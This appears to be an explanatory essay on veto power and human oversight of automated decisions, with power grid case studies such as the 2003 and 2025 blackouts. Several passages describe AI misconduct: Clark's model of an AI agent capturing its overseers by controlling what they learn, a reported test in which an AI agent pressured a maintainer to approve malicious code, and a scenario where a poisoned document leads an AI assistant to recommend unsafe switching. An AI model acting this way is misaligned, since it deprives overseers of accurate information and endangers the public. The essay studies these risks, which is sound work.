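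### Hierarchies and polyarchies

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz analysed the underlying trade-off in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) by asking how organisations choose among projects when the people judging them make mistakes. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if a lower office and then a higher office approve it. In a polyarchy, two offices work separately and either can approve a project alone, so one may approve a project that the other has rejected.

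Each of the illustrative reviewers from above approves 98 per cent of good actions and 70 per cent of harmful ones. A hierarchy of two such reviewers approves 96 per cent of the good actions and 49 per cent of the harmful ones, while a polyarchy of two approves nearly all the good ones and 91 per cent of the harmful ones. The better arrangement depends on how common harmful actions are, and on how much harm they do compared with the value of the good actions that a hierarchy would block.

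In this sense, a veto over the whole action creates a hierarchy even among people of equal rank, because the action proceeds only if every veto holder allows it. The dozen manufacturers form a polyarchy, because any one of them can act without the others. Ten firms with 1 GW each fall in between, because at least four must cooperate. Sah and Stiglitz studied such intermediate rules in a 1988 paper on committees.

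People call both arrangements decentralised, but a hierarchy distributes the power to refuse, while a polyarchy distributes the power to act. A polyarchy has obvious attractions in a market of small businesses, where a bad project ruins one investor. The case for a hierarchy is stronger for commands that can black out a region, because a bad approval does much more harm. Breaking up a dominant supplier gives nobody a veto over what its successors do, so it reduces danger mainly by limiting how much each command can affect.

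Sah and Stiglitz treat the quality of each person's judgement as given. Two things can change it when the number of people changes.

### Thinner responsibility

A reviewer who knows that four colleagues will look at the same action may look less carefully. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for a related problem in the military use of AI research, where researchers, universities, funders and procurement offices can each say that somebody else should have objected. The formula divides responsibility equally among n actors, then multiplies each share by the chance that the actors coordinate, which it takes to be αⁿ⁻¹. The enforceable part of the responsibility is therefore αⁿ⁻¹/n, or about 13 per cent with the paper's default values of α = 0.95 and n = 6.

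Most of the fall comes from the equal division. Even with perfect coordination, the formula gives only 17 per cent for six actors. A binding veto raises the figure to 100 per cent only because Sahoo and colleagues set it to that value, so their model cannot show that a veto works. The model describes how responsibility might be diluted but does not establish by how much.

The five reviewers would do worse than one reviewer working alone only if each one's chance of stopping a harmful action fell from 30 to below 7 per cent. Dividing one person's vigilance equally among the five would produce a fall that steep. Each would stop 6 per cent of harmful actions, and together they would stop 27 per cent, slightly fewer than the one person would have. Five reviewers who each lose half of their vigilance are still well worth having, because at 15 per cent each they would together stop 56 per cent.

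Sahoo and colleagues also model what happens to institutions that hold back while others don't. An institution that declines military funding loses the money to a competitor. In their equation, the more restraint competitors show, the more an institution gains by dropping its own. With the default values, every institution settles at a restraint of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. These inputs are assumptions too, but the mechanism matters for anyone who can refuse only a share of the work. A control room that declines an order is hard to replace within ten minutes, but when a software contractor declines a job, another may take it by the following week. The first contractor has then lost money without preventing the work.

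### Capturing the people who can refuse

Someone who wants a harmful action to go ahead can also try to win over the people who might stop it, and a small group is easier to win over than a large one. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) describes a version of this involving a hypothetical AI agent whose goal really is human welfare. Such an agent has no reason to harm humanity as a whole, but it may still gain by making sure its overseers never use their veto, for instance by controlling what they learn about its conduct.

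If an agent's goal is human welfare, the harm that manipulation does to its overseers counts against the plan. Clark argues that this harm carries very little weight when the overseers are few. Let ρ be the share of the population that holds the veto, μ the fraction of an overseer's welfare that the manipulation destroys (at most 1), and N the agent's net gain from capturing its overseers, as a share of everything its goal could achieve. The goal itself then deters capture only if N ≤ μρ.

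Clark puts the staff of all frontier AI laboratories and their regulators at about 20,000 people out of 8.1 billion, so ρ is about 2.5 in a million. If capture gained the agent even a thousandth of its goal, about 400 times as many people would need to hold the veto to deter it. In a community of 10,000 with 200 overseers drawn from its own members, ρ is 2 per cent, and the goal would deter any capture that gained the agent less than 2 per cent, provided manipulation destroyed the overseers' entire welfare. If the overseers came from outside the community, the agent would lose nothing by capturing them under a goal that counted only the community's welfare.

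The result depends on strong assumptions. The agent adds up welfare person by person, counts the loss of only the overseers it captures, and sees no value in being corrected. Clark also equates the most that the goal could achieve with the population's total welfare, and stipulates the figure of 20,000. An agent that expected its overseers to catch its mistakes would have a reason to keep them independent, however few they were. If living under captured overseers harms everyone they are supposed to protect, the loss to be counted grows with the whole population and the small ratio no longer matters.

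Bribery and threats raise a problem similar to the manipulation of Clark's overseers. The decision rule determines how many people an outsider must bribe or threaten. If any one of five reviewers can stop an action, the outsider must sway all five to be sure it goes ahead. If stopping it takes two refusals, swaying four is enough. In the example with ten firms, four compliant firms can cause harm even if the other six refuse.

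Single vetoes are much weaker against obstruction, because winning over one of the five reviewers is enough to block every action, including repairs. A dishonest reviewer can also demand something in return for letting actions pass. If two refusals are required, an obstructor must win over two reviewers, but someone pushing a harmful action through needs only four instead of all five. The choice depends on whether obstruction or an attempt to force through a harmful action is more likely.

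Capture is also hard to see from outside. Clark distinguishes it from earned trust, in which overseers with accurate information decide that they have no reason to step in. In both cases, nobody uses the veto. If control room staff have refused nothing for three years, the system may be excellent, or they may see only what its supplier lets them see. Checking the staff's information against an independent source can sometimes show which is true, but counting refusals cannot.

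When a decision depends on one person's approval, all the pressure falls on that person. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a 2026 test by the institute in which an AI agent tried to pressure an outside software maintainer into approving malicious code, and the maintainer refused.

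## Why a person with authority to stop a system may be unable to

A controller can be honest, independent and authorised to refuse, and still have no real chance of stopping a harmful action. The action may take effect before she understands it, or it may be one of several hundred that she has no time to review. Even with enough time, she may be unable to tell when the software is wrong because she has watched it work reliably for so long. Giving her more veto powers would not solve any of these problems.

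### The time condition

Stopping an action takes four steps: noticing it, understanding it, deciding to refuse it and carrying out the refusal. A veto can work only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until the effect is irreversible.

Both sides count from the moment the software makes its decision, and the time to act includes however long the equipment takes to respond.

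A person with authority to stop a system may not have enough time to do so. Suppose dispatching software routes a freight train onto a track where a repair crew is working. The controller needs two minutes to notice the route, four to confirm that the crew is still there, one to decide, and one to get the driver to brake, or eight minutes in total. If the train passes the last point where braking can prevent a collision 12 minutes after the software sets the route, she can stop it with four minutes to spare. If it passes that point after five minutes, she cannot prevent the collision, even though she has the same authority and the same radio. A faster radio would not help, because the first three steps alone take seven minutes.

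The controller may also sometimes need longer than the average of eight minutes. If she needs more than 12 minutes one time in five, she has no practical veto on those occasions, even in the easier case.

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on frontier AI in critical infrastructure, proposes measuring this whole interval, from the start of the unsafe behaviour until someone has contained it. This includes the time spent checking the alert, escalating it, getting approval and confirming that the danger is over. The review points out that security research mostly reports how accurate or fast a detector is. A detector that responds within a second is little help if staff then need 20 minutes to work out what the alert means.

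Understanding the situation can be the hardest step to shorten. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, notes that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has only been monitoring lacks that feel when an alarm sounds. If the train controller needed 15 minutes to understand the situation instead of four, she would take 19 minutes in all and fail even in the easier case.

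Bainbridge concluded from this that people can shut a process down by hand if it can safely run for several minutes while they work out what is happening. She argued that a failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the plant if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. For failures of intermediate speed, well-practised operators can sometimes gain time with a response they have rehearsed until they can do it without thinking.

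### How many decisions a person can review

Six people who each need three minutes per case can review 120 cases an hour. If the software makes 2,000 decisions an hour, they can review only 6 per cent of them. Reviewing every decision at that pace would take 100 people. If the six had to review them all, they would have just under 11 seconds for each.

If the six choose cases at random and stop three in ten of the harmful actions they look at, they stop less than 2 per cent of all harmful actions. If software instead sends them the most doubtful cases, and these include half of all harmful actions, they stop 15 per cent. But whoever writes the selection rule then controls which actions people can refuse. If the same model makes the decisions and selects the doubtful ones, it may rate its own mistakes as safe.

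Concentration increases the number of decisions per reviewer, because merged control rooms save money partly by employing fewer people. Suppose ten control rooms, each with three reviewers and responsible for one area, merge into one room with six reviewers, while the total stays at 2,000 decisions an hour. The last two rows of the table assume that a storm, or an error in a forecasting model that all ten areas use, produces 400 doubtful cases at once, spread evenly across the areas.

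| | Ten rooms, 30 reviewers | One room, six reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per reviewer per hour | 67 | 333 |
| Share of decisions they can review | 30% | 6% |
| Time to review 400 cases | 40 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Cases reviewed in the first 15 minutes | 150 | 30 |

A merged room that kept all 30 reviewers would do better than ten separate rooms on most days, because people in a quiet area could help a busy one. That advantage disappears when every area is busy at once, which shared models and identical thresholds make more likely.

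Actions that nobody has reviewed go ahead if the human is on the loop but wait if the human is in the loop, which slows the service until reviewers start approving faster. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of each decision as the strongest but slowest form of control, and warns that it degrades into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. The log shows a human approval for every action, whether the reviewer spent three minutes or three seconds on it.

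People who review automated decisions face similar pressure, according to Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan. He said they often have many cases and a tight schedule (reported by Noor Hindi in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, 2025).

### Watching software that is usually right

Giving operators fewer decisions would not keep them attentive. Bainbridge cited experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but someone still has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings does not help much, since people can copy numbers without taking them in.

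Checking the computer's decisions is harder still. A company installs an automatic system because the system decides faster than a person and uses more variables, so the operator cannot repeat the calculation in time to check it. She can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the company automated the decision because human judgement was inadequate for it, she has little basis for judging the result either. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

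Automatic control can also hide a developing fault. It compensates for a leak or a drifting temperature until it no longer can, so the operator sees normal readings for most of the time when stepping in would be easy. This makes the time condition harder to meet, because the operator takes longer to notice the fault but has no more time before it causes harm.

Operators may also lose the skill they need to take over. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, whereas inexperienced ones overshoot and correct repeatedly. Bainbridge argued that an expert who only monitors for years gradually becomes inexperienced again. After taking over, such a person may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. They also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job demands more skill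 than usual.

An operator with little recent practice is worse at recognising a bad decision by the software, and also worse at running the process by hand, which refusing the software requires. Even an operator who suspects a mistake may therefore reasonably prefer to let the software continue.

Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on staff who had learned the work before automation, and that the next generation would not have those skills. At one plant she mentioned, night-shift operators switched the process to manual unless managers were present. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people. The operators were also, against their employer's wishes, keeping up the skills they would need if the automation failed.

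Bainbridge recommended a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she also recommended teaching general strategies for unfamiliar problems. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice at work. A company that buys automation to reduce staff costs has a reason to resist that conclusion. Bainbridge based the paper's argument on other people's studies, not on an experiment of her own.

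### Experiments with automated advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to do nothing because the system has given no warning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations labelled as AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. Participants corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, and those who viewed AI more favourably also corrected fewer. Having to file a report after every override adds the same kind of effort.

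*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the public. Participants made an identification, received advice that might contradict it, and could then change their answer. The researchers counted a switch to follow incorrect AI advice as automation bias. The rates in the two groups were 9.0 and 3.9 per cent (143 and 20 cases). These rates are fairly low, but participants had committed to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas a control room operator often sees the recommendation first and may never form a separate opinion. The experiment also did not test whether people fail to act when the system gives no alert, which is the more likely error for someone whose job is to interrupt it.

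People can also trust the machine too little. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), 377 people judged from photographs whether someone was over 21. They were right 61.8 per cent of the time on their own and 66.2 per cent after seeing an AI system's recommendation. The AI alone was right on 76.2 per cent of the images. Participants left their judgement unchanged in 78.6 per cent of cases. On average, they rated their confidence in their first answers at about 74 out of 100, well above their accuracy, and underestimated the AI's accuracy at about 68.

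When these people had the final say, the results were about ten percentage points worse than if they had followed the AI every time. In a control room, many of their refusals would have been false stops. But the task was simple, and a wrong guess about someone's age harms nobody, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a trained operator would make either mistake.

Evidence from control rooms is much thinner. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested 92 people on a simulator of a formaldehyde plant. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25. The researchers divided them into four groups of 23. The first group had unfiltered alarms and paper procedures. The second had an alarm system that removed less important warnings, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both of these plus an AI system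 that gave advice.

In the hardest of three scenarios, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms. The operator could not repair the fault from the control room and had to spend 18 minutes keeping the reactor from overheating or shutting down, by which time a colleague on site would in theory have fixed the cooling. This is buying time in Bainbridge's sense. The researchers also recorded how quickly people reacted, which procedures and screens they opened, and which alarms they silenced, to find out whether these records could predict that an operator was about to fail. A plant could collect this information without attaching sensors to anyone and use it to send help before time runs out.

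In a simulated control room study, *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) found that AI support could improve operators' performance and reduce their mental workload. But they also found a trade-off with situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what the plant is doing, which may decline as operators come to depend on the guidance. An operator can therefore handle ordinary faults better with the tool but be less prepared for when it is wrong.

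All three of Amazu and colleagues' scenarios began with a failure of plant equipment rather than bad advice from the AI, so they are a better test of whether AI helps people manage a fault than of whether people would refuse the AI. Little evidence about refusal is available yet from working control rooms. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) described the use of AI decision support by transmission grid operators as "still in its infancy". One of the first such tools in use, GridOptions, offers operators several plans for relieving congestion on the network. Operators can choose among these plans rather than only accept or reject a single answer, but an error in the tool's model could affect every plan.

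### What frontier AI may change

Thapa and colleagues distinguish nominal authority from effective control during an incident, which closely matches the difference between a formal and a practical veto. They argue that frontier AI, by which they mean large general-purpose systems such as language models and the agents built on them, widens the gap between authority and control.

Part of the argument is that an agent that can use tools may work so fast that it completes a series of actions before anyone has reviewed the first. Another part is that automation bias is likely to get worse, because language models produce persuasive text and companies use them for many different tasks. An operator has some reason to ask where a bare number from a forecasting program came from, but may not ask when a fluent explanation seems to have answered the question already. A further concern is that infrastructure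 operators who use the same model share a blind spot.

In one scenario, an electricity company uses an AI assistant from an outside vendor. An attacker corrupts a document that the assistant consults, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. A tired operator with little time accepts it because it looks consistent with procedure. The scenario is invented, but each step is believable.

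For their review, Thapa and colleagues screened 250 publications and other documents, kept 226 and sorted them by the questions they addressed. Forty dealt with control authority and 23 with failures that spread between systems. They say that these counts do not show how often incidents happen, and that the evidence on spreading failures is sparse. So the claims that frontier AI widens the gap, worsens automation bias and outpaces approval are arguments from a qualitative reading of other work. The speed claim needs the least extra evidence, because anyone who knows how fast an agent acts and how long a review takes can check it with the time condition. The review does not settle whether operators defer more to a language model than to older software, which would need to be tested in experiments.

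### Can better conditions make oversight work?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments and found two flaws. The first is that people are unable to do the oversight the policies require. The second is that the policies assume people can do it, which makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm. Having a human reviewer creates a false sense of security, and when the algorithm causes harm, the blame can shift to the operator and away from the agency that chose it and the company that sold it.

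A company might win approval for a remote control system by promising that an engineer in the control room can always override it, then give that engineer 333 decisions an hour to review. If a bad command gets through, an investigator will find the engineer's name in the log. Without the promise, a regulator might have required a limit on what one command can do, which would have protected people even if the engineer noticed nothing.

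The usual reply is that these are design failures, and that better training, better interfaces and more time can restore real oversight, but Green does not think better training and design are enough to make the policies work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* looks for ways the user interface can support the overseer. Other researchers have tested "cognitive forcing functions", which prompt people to think more carefully about a recommendation, according to *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026). The EU's AI Act is milder and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025).

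The experiments partly support the reply. If people correct fewer errors when doing so takes more effort, making refusal easier should help, and an interface designer can do that at little expense. Simulated operators performed better with AI support, so good tools matter. Infrastructure may also suit human oversight better than the government decisions Green studied. An official who denies someone a benefit may never learn whether the decision was right, while a plant operator often sees the effect of an action within minutes. Bainbridge held that useful knowledge of a process develops only through that kind of use and feedback.

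If training had taught participants in the photograph experiment exactly how accurate they and the AI were, their best policy with no other information would have been to accept every recommendation. This would have raised their accuracy by about ten percentage points but stopped none of the AI's mistakes. To refuse well, a person needs a source of information the AI lacks, such as a separate measurement, a phone call to someone on site or a second model. Training can teach people to use such a source but cannot replace it.

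Giving reviewers more time is largely a question of money. Reviewing 2,000 decisions an hour at three minutes each takes 100 reviewers at every hour of the day, and no operator that automated to save staff will hire them. A company could instead let the software make routine decisions within tight limits and send people only the few with large or irreversible effects. Six reviewers could handle 120 of those an hour, as long as the cases did not all arrive together and each left enough time to act.

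So Green's criticism is strongest for fast, high-volume decisions where the reviewer sees only what the software provides. For a few slow decisions, reviewed by practised people with their own information, the reply is plausible but largely untested. Green would require an agency to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm. A control room could gather such evidence on a simulator by mixing wrong recommendations into a shift with the usual volume of decisions and counting how many the staff stop in time.

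## Who can refuse a command in a power grid

Equipment in substations and power plants makes the fastest decisions in a power grid, using limits that engineers chose months or years earlier. These decisions never reach control room staff, so a simulator can't test staff on them. People can take part only in the slower decisions, where they have minutes or hours.

### Control at different speeds

The reaction times below are typical values and vary between grids.

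| Layer | Reaction time | Who sets the rule | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relays | About a tenth of a second | Equipment owners, within grid codes | Nobody at the time; engineers when they choose the settings |
| Automatic load shedding | Under a second once frequency crosses a limit | Grid operators and regulators | Nobody at the time; planners when they write the scheme |
| Generation control | Seconds to minutes | Grid operators, under terms that plant owners accept | Plant staff, by leaving automatic control |
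| Operator instructions | Minutes to about half an hour | Regulators and standards bodies | The recipient, on listed grounds |
| Day-ahead scheduling | Hours | Market operators and regulators | Plant owners and the grid operator |

A protective relay measures the current or voltage at a piece of equipment and opens a circuit breaker when the reading crosses a limit. It has to act fast because a short circuit can quickly wreck a transformer. Automatic load shedding uses similar relays across a whole region. When a sudden loss of generation lowers the grid's frequency, the relays disconnect blocks of customers that planners chose in advance, starting at 49 hertz in continental Europe. Neither the customers nor the control room operators can refuse the disconnection at that point.

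Power plants respond to changes in grid frequency on their own within seconds. Central software then sends them new output targets to bring supply and demand back into balance. At one target every four seconds, a plant receives 900 an hour, so its staff cannot judge each one. They can take the plant off automatic control for a while if their agreement with the grid operator allows it, but they cannot use this to refuse a single target and still follow the rest.

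Control room staff have more time for problems such as an overloaded line, which can carry too much current for a while before it overheats. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, describe the "Last Time To Decide", which is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If the line will disconnect itself in 20 minutes and a power plant needs 12 minutes to change its output, the operator has to decide within eight. This is the time condition expressed as a deadline. The paper, whose authors include staff of the French and Dutch grid operators, says engineers still look for solutions by hand and check them in a simulation. They may have time to check only one or two ideas.

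Commands are easiest to refuse the day before the power is delivered. Plant owners can decline to offer power, and the grid operator can reject an unsafe schedule and order other plants to run. These decisions cost money but don't disconnect anyone. But the people making them have to judge a forecast that depends on equipment behaving as its owners have promised.

### Which instructions bind

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the grid rules that applied in Louisiana. Its standard *TOP-001-6* covers orders from *transmission operators*, which run the high-voltage lines in an area, and *balancing authorities*, which keep supply and demand equal. Each must obey the other's operating instructions, and companies that run power plants or local distribution networks must obey both. Under the wording of IRO-001-4 in NERC's petition to US regulators, all four groups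 must obey the reliability coordinator, which is MISO's role in Louisiana.

Both standards let a recipient decline an order on the same grounds as Entergy: the action is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. NERC's *Standard TOP-001-3* (2015), a draft of an earlier version, explains why the drafters included physical impossibility. A transmission operator that does not know the recipient's system might ask for something that cannot be done. The drafters recognised that the person giving an order may know less than the person receiving it, but they let the recipient use that knowledge only to object that the equipment cannot do what is asked, not that the action is a mistake.

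Refusing a command also takes some preparation. TOP-001-6 requires the recipient to tell the issuer that it cannot comply, and later to produce a copy of the requirement that compliance would have violated. This discourages invented excuses, and it means an operator with ten minutes to respond needs to know which document supports a refusal.

Transmission operators have more freedom when a neighbour asks for help. They are required to help only if the neighbour has already taken comparable emergency measures. An operator can therefore refuse to cut off its own customers for a neighbour that has not yet cut off any of its own. This allows the operator to judge whether the request is fair as well as whether it is feasible.

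When two organisations have different operating limits for the same equipment, TOP-001-6 requires the transmission operator to follow the stricter one. The rule covers limits, not study results, so it would not have settled the whole disagreement between Entergy and MISO. But it shows that the drafters preferred to risk an unnecessary restriction rather than an overload.

The standard applies to the organisations that run the grid, not to households, inverter manufacturers or software suppliers. Their right to decline under it covers only instructions that somebody receives, so it does not cover a remote command sent straight to the equipment.

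### Why grids need someone in charge

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) put the lost load at 61,800 megawatts. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

It began in the area of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. According to the chronology in BTW Media, the company's alarm software failed at about 2:14 p.m. The first of its major lines to touch a tree disconnected at 3:05. The operators did not know that their alarms had stopped, so the lack of warnings made the grid look healthy. More lines failed over the next hour, and just after 4:06 the failures began to spread out of control. They reached much of the north-east within seven minutes, according to the Los Angeles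 Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

Operators therefore had about an hour after the first line failed, far longer than staff had in Jackson. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reported that investigators had concluded FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) estimated that the company would have needed to cut about 1,500 megawatts, roughly a fortieth of what the region lost.

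Nobody else ordered that cut either. MISO was FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, but its monitoring software gave it no reliable picture of the grid for most of the afternoon. It also had no joint procedure with PJM, the neighbouring coordinator, for dealing with a problem near their shared border. The Task Force asked for clearer authority in emergencies. It also wanted to protect operators who disconnect customers under approved rules from liability and retaliation, the fear of which gives operators a personal reason to wait.

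The danger in Ohio was that nobody gave an order, so more vetoes would not have helped. Anyone who trusted the silent alarms would have thought an order to disconnect Cleveland was a mistake. The case supports having one organisation that can see the whole region and require others to act. It also shows that this organisation needs its own information, because its authority was little use while its software was down.

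The Task Force's leading recommendation was to replace voluntary guidelines with mandatory rules, which Congress provided for in 2005. The duty to obey that limited Entergy in 2025 therefore grew partly out of a disaster in which too few people acted. TOP-001-6 also requires transmission operators to ensure that the grid is assessed at least every 30 minutes, and to tell their coordinator about any unplanned monitoring outage of 30 minutes or more. Control room operators must have authority to approve planned outages of their monitoring equipment, so they can refuse to let maintenance staff switch off the alarms at a bad time.

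No AI was involved in the 2003 blackout. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes it to the decisions and inaction of people and organisations, including those responsible for trimming the trees, and rejects the idea that the alarm software or a tree caused it.

### The collapse that outran its operators

The blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 left operators far less time. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, published an expert panel's findings in March 2026. The times below come from the panel's briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), and from *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's account of the full report.

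| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Two episodes of oscillation; Spanish and French operators damp them, which also raises voltages |
| 12:32:00 | Voltages begin to rise at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | A further 928 megawatts disconnect across several provinces |
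| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France open |
| 12:33:24 | The last cable to France disconnects |

An operator who noticed the voltage rise the moment it began would have had 57 seconds before the Granada transformer disconnected. The lines to France opened within the next 24 seconds.

Each disconnection made the next more likely. The disconnected plants had been absorbing reactive power, which held the voltage down, so the voltage rose further when they stopped. Relays at other plants then detected that the voltage was too high and disconnected those plants too, without approval from anyone there.

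Operators had the authority and equipment to lower the voltage, but lacked the time and some of the information. They could have used *shunt reactors*, large coils that absorb reactive power. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of the Spanish reactors' capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some of the other reactors during the oscillations, when voltage was low, and had to reconnect them by hand. According to pv magazine, they also had no live view of the difference between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying.

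Automatic load shedding worked as designed but did not prevent the collapse. Its designers had prepared for a shortage of generation that lowers the frequency, but this collapse started with high voltage, and disconnecting customers can raise voltage further. No operator could have recognised the mismatch and stopped the scheme in time.

The plants that disconnected had many different owners, but similar voltage limits made their equipment act together, which shows the risk of relying on dispersed ownership alone. Spain let its 400-kilovolt grid reach 435 kilovolts, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. Some owners had set their relays to disconnect earlier than the rules allowed, and some of those relays did so without any delay.

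Power Magazine puts the generation lost before the collapse at more than 2.5 gigawatts, below the 3 gigawatts that DNV used as its limit for a significant loss. DNV had worried more about voltage than about missing power, and events in Spain support that concern. The danger of a single command therefore depends on where the equipment is and how it affects voltage, as well as on how much capacity it controls.

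The panel found in simulations that more spare capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade, so better decisions were possible earlier. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, said it had planned the day on the assumption that every plant would meet its legal obligations. It blamed generators that failed to control voltage and said its own reactors had worked correctly. The company had an interest in defending its own conduct, and the panel found weaknesses in its manual switching as well as in the generators and the regulations. One of the panel's 49 members was a Red Eléctrica employee, though experts from unaffected operators led the panel. The panel did not assign legal responsibility.

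The panel recommends switching shunt reactors automatically. This would remove the operator from the decision, which is reasonable when voltage can rise out of control within a minute. But an error in the switching rule would affect every reactor at once. The panel also wants Spain to keep its grid at or below 420 kilovolts, which would leave more margin for such an error. Both recommendations are voluntary.

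The panel traced the collapse to settings, slow switching and weak rules rather than to a decision by AI.

### Thermostats, heat pumps and car chargers

Households also took part in the Spanish collapse, mostly without knowing it. Small rooftop solar systems disconnected when the voltage rose, and their owners' homes began drawing power from the grid. This is partly why net demand on local networks increased by about 317 megawatts. Grid operators could neither see nor control most of these systems.

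Utilities have usually paid households for some control over their equipment. On 30 August 2022, during hot weather in Colorado, Xcel Energy locked about 22,000 customers out of their smart thermostats for several hours. These customers had joined a programme that paid them $100 for enrolling and $25 a year to let the company reduce their air conditioning. They could normally override a change, but Xcel had reserved the right to prevent this in an emergency. The company said this was the first time it had done so in the programme's six years.

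Customers had joined the programme voluntarily, but on that afternoon none of them could refuse the command from the thermostat. They had agreed to the emergency lockout long before they knew how hot their homes would be or who would be in them. If each air conditioner drew 3 kilowatts, a single command covered at most 66 megawatts, about a seventh of what Entergy cut in New Orleans. Xcel ran a conventional demand-reduction programme, and the public accounts contain no sign that an AI system decided on the lockout.

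Germany gives owners of large new electrical devices less choice but limits how far grid operators can cut their power. Section 14a of its Energy Industry Act lets the Federal Network Agency set the terms on which local grid operators control such devices. Under the agency's rules, in force since January 2024, an operator may temporarily reduce the power going to a heat pump, car charger, air conditioner or home battery when the local network would otherwise overload. The rules cover new devices that draw more than 4.2 kilowatts. The operator must leave each device at least 4.2 kilowatts and may not reduce the household's ordinary supply. Germans call this *dimming*, because the device keeps running.

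A car on an 11-kilowatt charger gets 8.4 kilowatt-hours in two hours of dimming, instead of 22. The smaller charge is inconvenient but still covers a typical commute.

Under the rules, a grid operator may also no longer refuse or delay connecting a new heat pump or charger because the local network is too weak. In return, the household loses the right to full power at all times, but it pays lower network charges.

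A Colorado customer could leave the programme, but the owner of a new German heat pump cannot opt out of having its power reduced. The German owner does know in advance the minimum power a command must leave. For a device that follows commands within seconds, such a limit may protect people better than a right to object. It does not protect the grid from a faulty command that reduces power to a million chargers at once and then restores it to all of them at the same moment.

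AI could make such control more common. The research organisation RAND modelled a very cold week in Europe in which AI automatically adjusted heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings. In the model, this more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 per cent. RAND also warned that an AI system might divert energy from older, less efficient homes if this improved the grid's overall performance. A guaranteed minimum supply would prevent the most severe cuts, whatever software sent the command.

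### Wind farms that ran without their operators

Remote control can also fail, as it did during an attack on Poland's grid on 29 December 2025. Intruders attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team. The intruders broke into the substations where the farms connect to the grid, damaged the software inside control devices and deleted files. Local grid operators lost communication with the farms and could no longer control them remotely.

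Security Affairs' *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* reported that the farms kept producing electricity. Their turbines and inverters could run without a continuous signal from the grid operator, so they kept working when the connection was lost. This fallback was good for the public because it prevented the attack on 30 sites from causing a sudden loss of generation.

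It also meant that the grid operators could no longer tell the farms to stop or reduce their output. Substations like these usually have no staff, so somebody would have had to travel to each site. If voltage had risen that day as it did in Spain, the operators would have lost one of their ways to respond. Equipment that keeps running when its connection fails protects supply but weakens the operator's power to refuse further production. DNV's idea of a predictable emergency mode for inverters is an attempt to keep both supply and control, by deciding beforehand how much power they should produce when their connection fails.

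The same campaign hit a large combined heat and power plant. In August, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed an attack on a second such plant, in which the intruders used a private mobile network of the kind companies use to reach remote equipment. Investigators had not seen that method before. They disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska blamed a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos pointed with moderate confidence to Sandworm, according to The Hacker News (2026). None of these accounts attributes the attack to AI.

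### What AI does in control rooms

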